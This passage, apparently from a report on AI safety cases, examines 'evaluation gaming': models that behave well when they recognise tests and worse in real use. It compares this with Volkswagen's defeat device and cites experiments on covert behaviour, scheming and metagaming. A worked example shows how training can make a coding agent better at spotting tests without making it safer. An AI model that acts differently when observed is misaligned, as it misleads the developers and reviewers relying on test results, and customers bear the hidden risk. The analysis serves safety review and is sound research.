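Volkswagen's diesel cars are a harder objection, because they behaved differently when they were being tested. In September 2015, US regulators accused the company of installing software that recognised a laboratory emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. The cars ran their full pollution controls during the test but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. More laboratory tests would only have produced more clean results. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment, and European regulators later made road tests part of the approval of new cars. US regulators already called such software a "defeat device" and had banned it long before.

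So both the failure and a remedy existed before AI agents. If a developer deliberately trains a model to behave well only in official tests, the model effectively contains a defeat device, and regulators can treat it as one. But the comparison fails in two respects.

Engineers wrote the software Volkswagen used to cheat emissions tests, so investigators could look for it in the code, question the people responsible and punish them. An AI model can learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. There is no line of code to find, and the developer may be as unaware of the behavior as the regulator.

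Road tests also worked because the cars polluted all the time, at many times the legal limit, so a few drives were enough to detect it. To confirm from real use that the coding agent stays within its limit, the company would need about 30,000 customer tasks without a loss, and the customers would bear the risk. A developer cannot acceptably run the equivalent of a road test for an event that kills 1,000 people. Monitoring real use can reveal frequent, minor faults, but developers need another remedy for rare, serious ones.

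### Whether AI systems do it, and whether sampling helps

The second premise has reasonable support. In Anthropic's experiments on misbehaving agents, which Solicitors Journal summarises, models acted less harmfully when they described the scenario as a test than when they took it to be real. This is only a correlation, because the scenarios a model recognises as tests may also be the ones least likely to elicit harmful behaviour. Experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research are better evidence, because suppressing or inserting thoughts about being tested changed the models' covert behaviour. Neither set of experiments shows how common the effect is in ordinary products.

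An agent that has learned to seek a high score has a reason to conceal a shortcut from whoever awards the score, even if it has no malicious goals. War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* reports that OpenAI used the word "metagaming" for agents that reasoned about the evaluation itself during the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

The third premise is true of larger samples, but better sampling could help. The coding agent that recognised 99% of tests would mistake 300 of 30,000 test tasks for real ones and lose data on about 3 of them. That is a loss rate of one in 100, the same rate that customers would see. If the testers knew which 300 tasks had fooled the agent, they could ignore the other 29,700 and estimate that rate correctly.

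Mathematically, evaluation gaming is a distribution shift in which the agent's belief about whether a task is real differs between testing and use. Testers can correct for a difference in the share of long sessions because they can measure session length. They can't observe what the agent believes, so a reviewer who compares the mix of test tasks with the mix of customer tasks will find a match and miss the shift.

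Making tests harder to recognise still helps. If the agent could not tell them from real work, the problem would disappear, at least until a more capable agent found a new clue.

### Whether reactivity already covers it

The psychological term "reactivity" describes evaluation gaming well, and a reviewer who knew the term would ask whether the agent could tell it was being tested. Under the first condition, that nearly rules out a new category. But evaluation gaming differs from reactivity in what happens after the test.

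A psychologist doesn't usually retrain the volunteers on their results, but AI developers routinely use test results to correct a model. Suppose the agent recognises 90% of tests and loses data on 1% of the tasks it takes for real, so that the measured loss rate is one in 1,000. The company trains it until the measured rate falls to one in 10,000. There are two ways this could have happened:

Safer agent: 0.10 × 0.001 = 1 in 10,000

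Better at recognising tests: 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10,000

In the first case, the agent has become ten times safer. In the second, it now recognises 99% of tests and is just as dangerous to customers as before. The company's records would look the same in both cases. This worry has some basis in practice. Christiano (2026), an AI researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, says in the lecture series *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise cheating.

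Engineers usually find a fault, fix it and test again. With evaluation gaming, the fix can teach the agent to recognise the test, which then no longer shows whether the fault is gone. The company should therefore keep some tests out of training altogether, and check after each repair whether the agent has become better at recognising tests. Schools that coach pupils for an exam have a similar problem, which Goodhart's law describes. But the psychologists' advice to hide the test doesn't cover repairs, and Goodhart's law doesn't cover systems that can tell when they are being measured. A safety reviewer has to deal with both at once, which justifies a separate entry for evaluation gaming under reactivity.

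### Safety engineers and AI safety researchers

Many safety engineers think it is a mistake to start by asking which AI failures need their own categories, because most safety cases for advanced AI already fail by the standards of other industries. In aerospace, as Feakins and colleagues describe it, engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its development, and testing is only one step. AI developers tend to argue that a finished model is safe because they tested it and found nothing wrong. In one published argument about hacking, Feakins and colleagues found the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" resting directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. AI researchers recommend safety cases because other industries have used them successfully, but Feakins and colleagues think that record is irrelevant if the AI version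 leaves out those industries' methods.

Bloomfield and Rushby divide traditional safety engineering into eight steps. They found that even "guaranteed safe AI", which they regard as an exception to the generally weak methods in AI, covers only three. The missing steps include the search for hazards and the check that the safety requirements deal with those hazards, two of the steps they consider most likely to go wrong. Habli and colleagues defend their whole-system approach with the example of a model that could help a non-expert make a biological weapon. They say the model cannot cause harm on its own, because harm also requires someone with the intention and the resources.

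The evidence so far mostly supports the engineers. When outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's safety case about scheming, their main objections were to undefined terms, an undefined system and an unsupported premise, all of which would also be faults in a railway safety case. AI researchers also sometimes rediscover old problems. Joshua Clymer, who co-wrote one of the first papers on safety cases for advanced AI, says in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* that writing them has improved his thinking, and gives the example of problems that are too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in deployment. Littlewood and Strigini worked out the mathematics of this in 1993.

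Long, who is part of York's own research community, argues that the older methods are not ready to use. When engineers try to apply them to a very capable AI system, he says, they immediately run into unsolved scientific problems in agent foundations, a field of theory about what it means for something to be an agent with goals and beliefs. For example, the first step in assurance is to draw a boundary between the system and its environment. Engineers who draw it too narrowly miss risks they are responsible for, while those who draw it too widely have to answer for risks they can't control.

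Both difficulties can arise with the coding agent. Suppose it writes a clean-up script that will run on a customer's server every night for years. If the script is outside the boundary, the safety case doesn't cover the files the script may delete. If it is inside, the system grows with every task, and the company is responsible for programs that customers may since have edited. Agent-foundations researchers call the general problem embedded agency. Classical theory treats an agent as separate from the world it reasons about, but a real agent is part of that world. *Embedded agency as a lens on LLM systems* goes further than Long and questions whether anyone can give strong assurances about a system not designed to be formally verifiable.

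The meaning of "lacks the capability" is also unsettled, and on this point the engineers agree. Habli and colleagues complain that AI researchers rarely define "capability". They cite a definition from the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which covers the tasks a system can perform and how well it performs them. This definition doesn't settle whether a model lacks an ability if it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, or only with a tool that somebody releases next year.

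Engineers can settle some of these questions by convention. The company doesn't need a theory of agency to promise that it will answer for any script its agent wrote in the past 90 days, or to define "cannot" as fewer than one success in 10,000 attempts with today's tools. A convention doesn't help when the question is whether a model is honest. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) rests on four claims:

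- The model has become good at debate.
- A model that is good at debate is mostly honest.
- It will not become significantly less honest during deployment.
- The setting can tolerate some errors.

A reviewer could apply older standards to the last claim. The second claim is an unproven theory about how training shapes a model, and the sketch presents it with a list of research problems that need solving first.

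The two sides disagree about which failures would remain if a developer met every established standard. An example from Feakins and colleagues suggests that evaluation gaming would remain. They cite training by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%, to illustrate how engineers reduce a risk and then decide whether to accept what remains. But part of that drop may have come from the models becoming more aware that they were being tested. A developer could identify the hazard, apply a control and record the remaining risk, as the engineers recommend, and still underestimate that risk.

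Feakins and colleagues don't claim the older methods are complete, and they expect many of the quantitative ones to struggle with advanced AI. The engineers have the better argument about where to start, because a company that hasn't defined its system can't learn much from a sophisticated test of whether its model games evaluations. But a company that has met the older standards would still have to ask whether its model recognised the tests as tests.

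### What a longer list costs

Every extra category takes up a reviewer's time. Suppose a safety case has 100 steps, and the reviewer checks each for six kinds of error: a fault of argument, a Type III error and the four failures of validity. At five minutes a check, this takes 50 hours. Adding all five candidates would raise the total to about 92 hours, while adding only evaluation gaming would raise it to about 58. A reviewer with only 50 hours would have to spend less time on each check.

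Overlapping categories also make reviews harder to compare. In the earlier example, one reviewer found 10 faults and another found 8, with 4 in common, which suggested about 20 faults in total. Suppose one reviewer had labeled two of the shared faults "distribution shift", the other had labeled them "external validity", and whoever compared the reports didn't recognize them as the same faults. The overlap would drop to 2, the estimate would double to 40, and the company might spend weeks looking for faults that don't exist.

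A new category can also give a developer an excuse. If the coding agent loses data in long sessions, the company may blame evaluation gaming, which sounds like an unsolved scientific problem, rather than admit that it tested only 30 long sessions. A reviewer can guard against this by checking the ordinary explanations first. If the agent also loses data in long sessions that it openly describes as tests, the company should have tested more long sessions.
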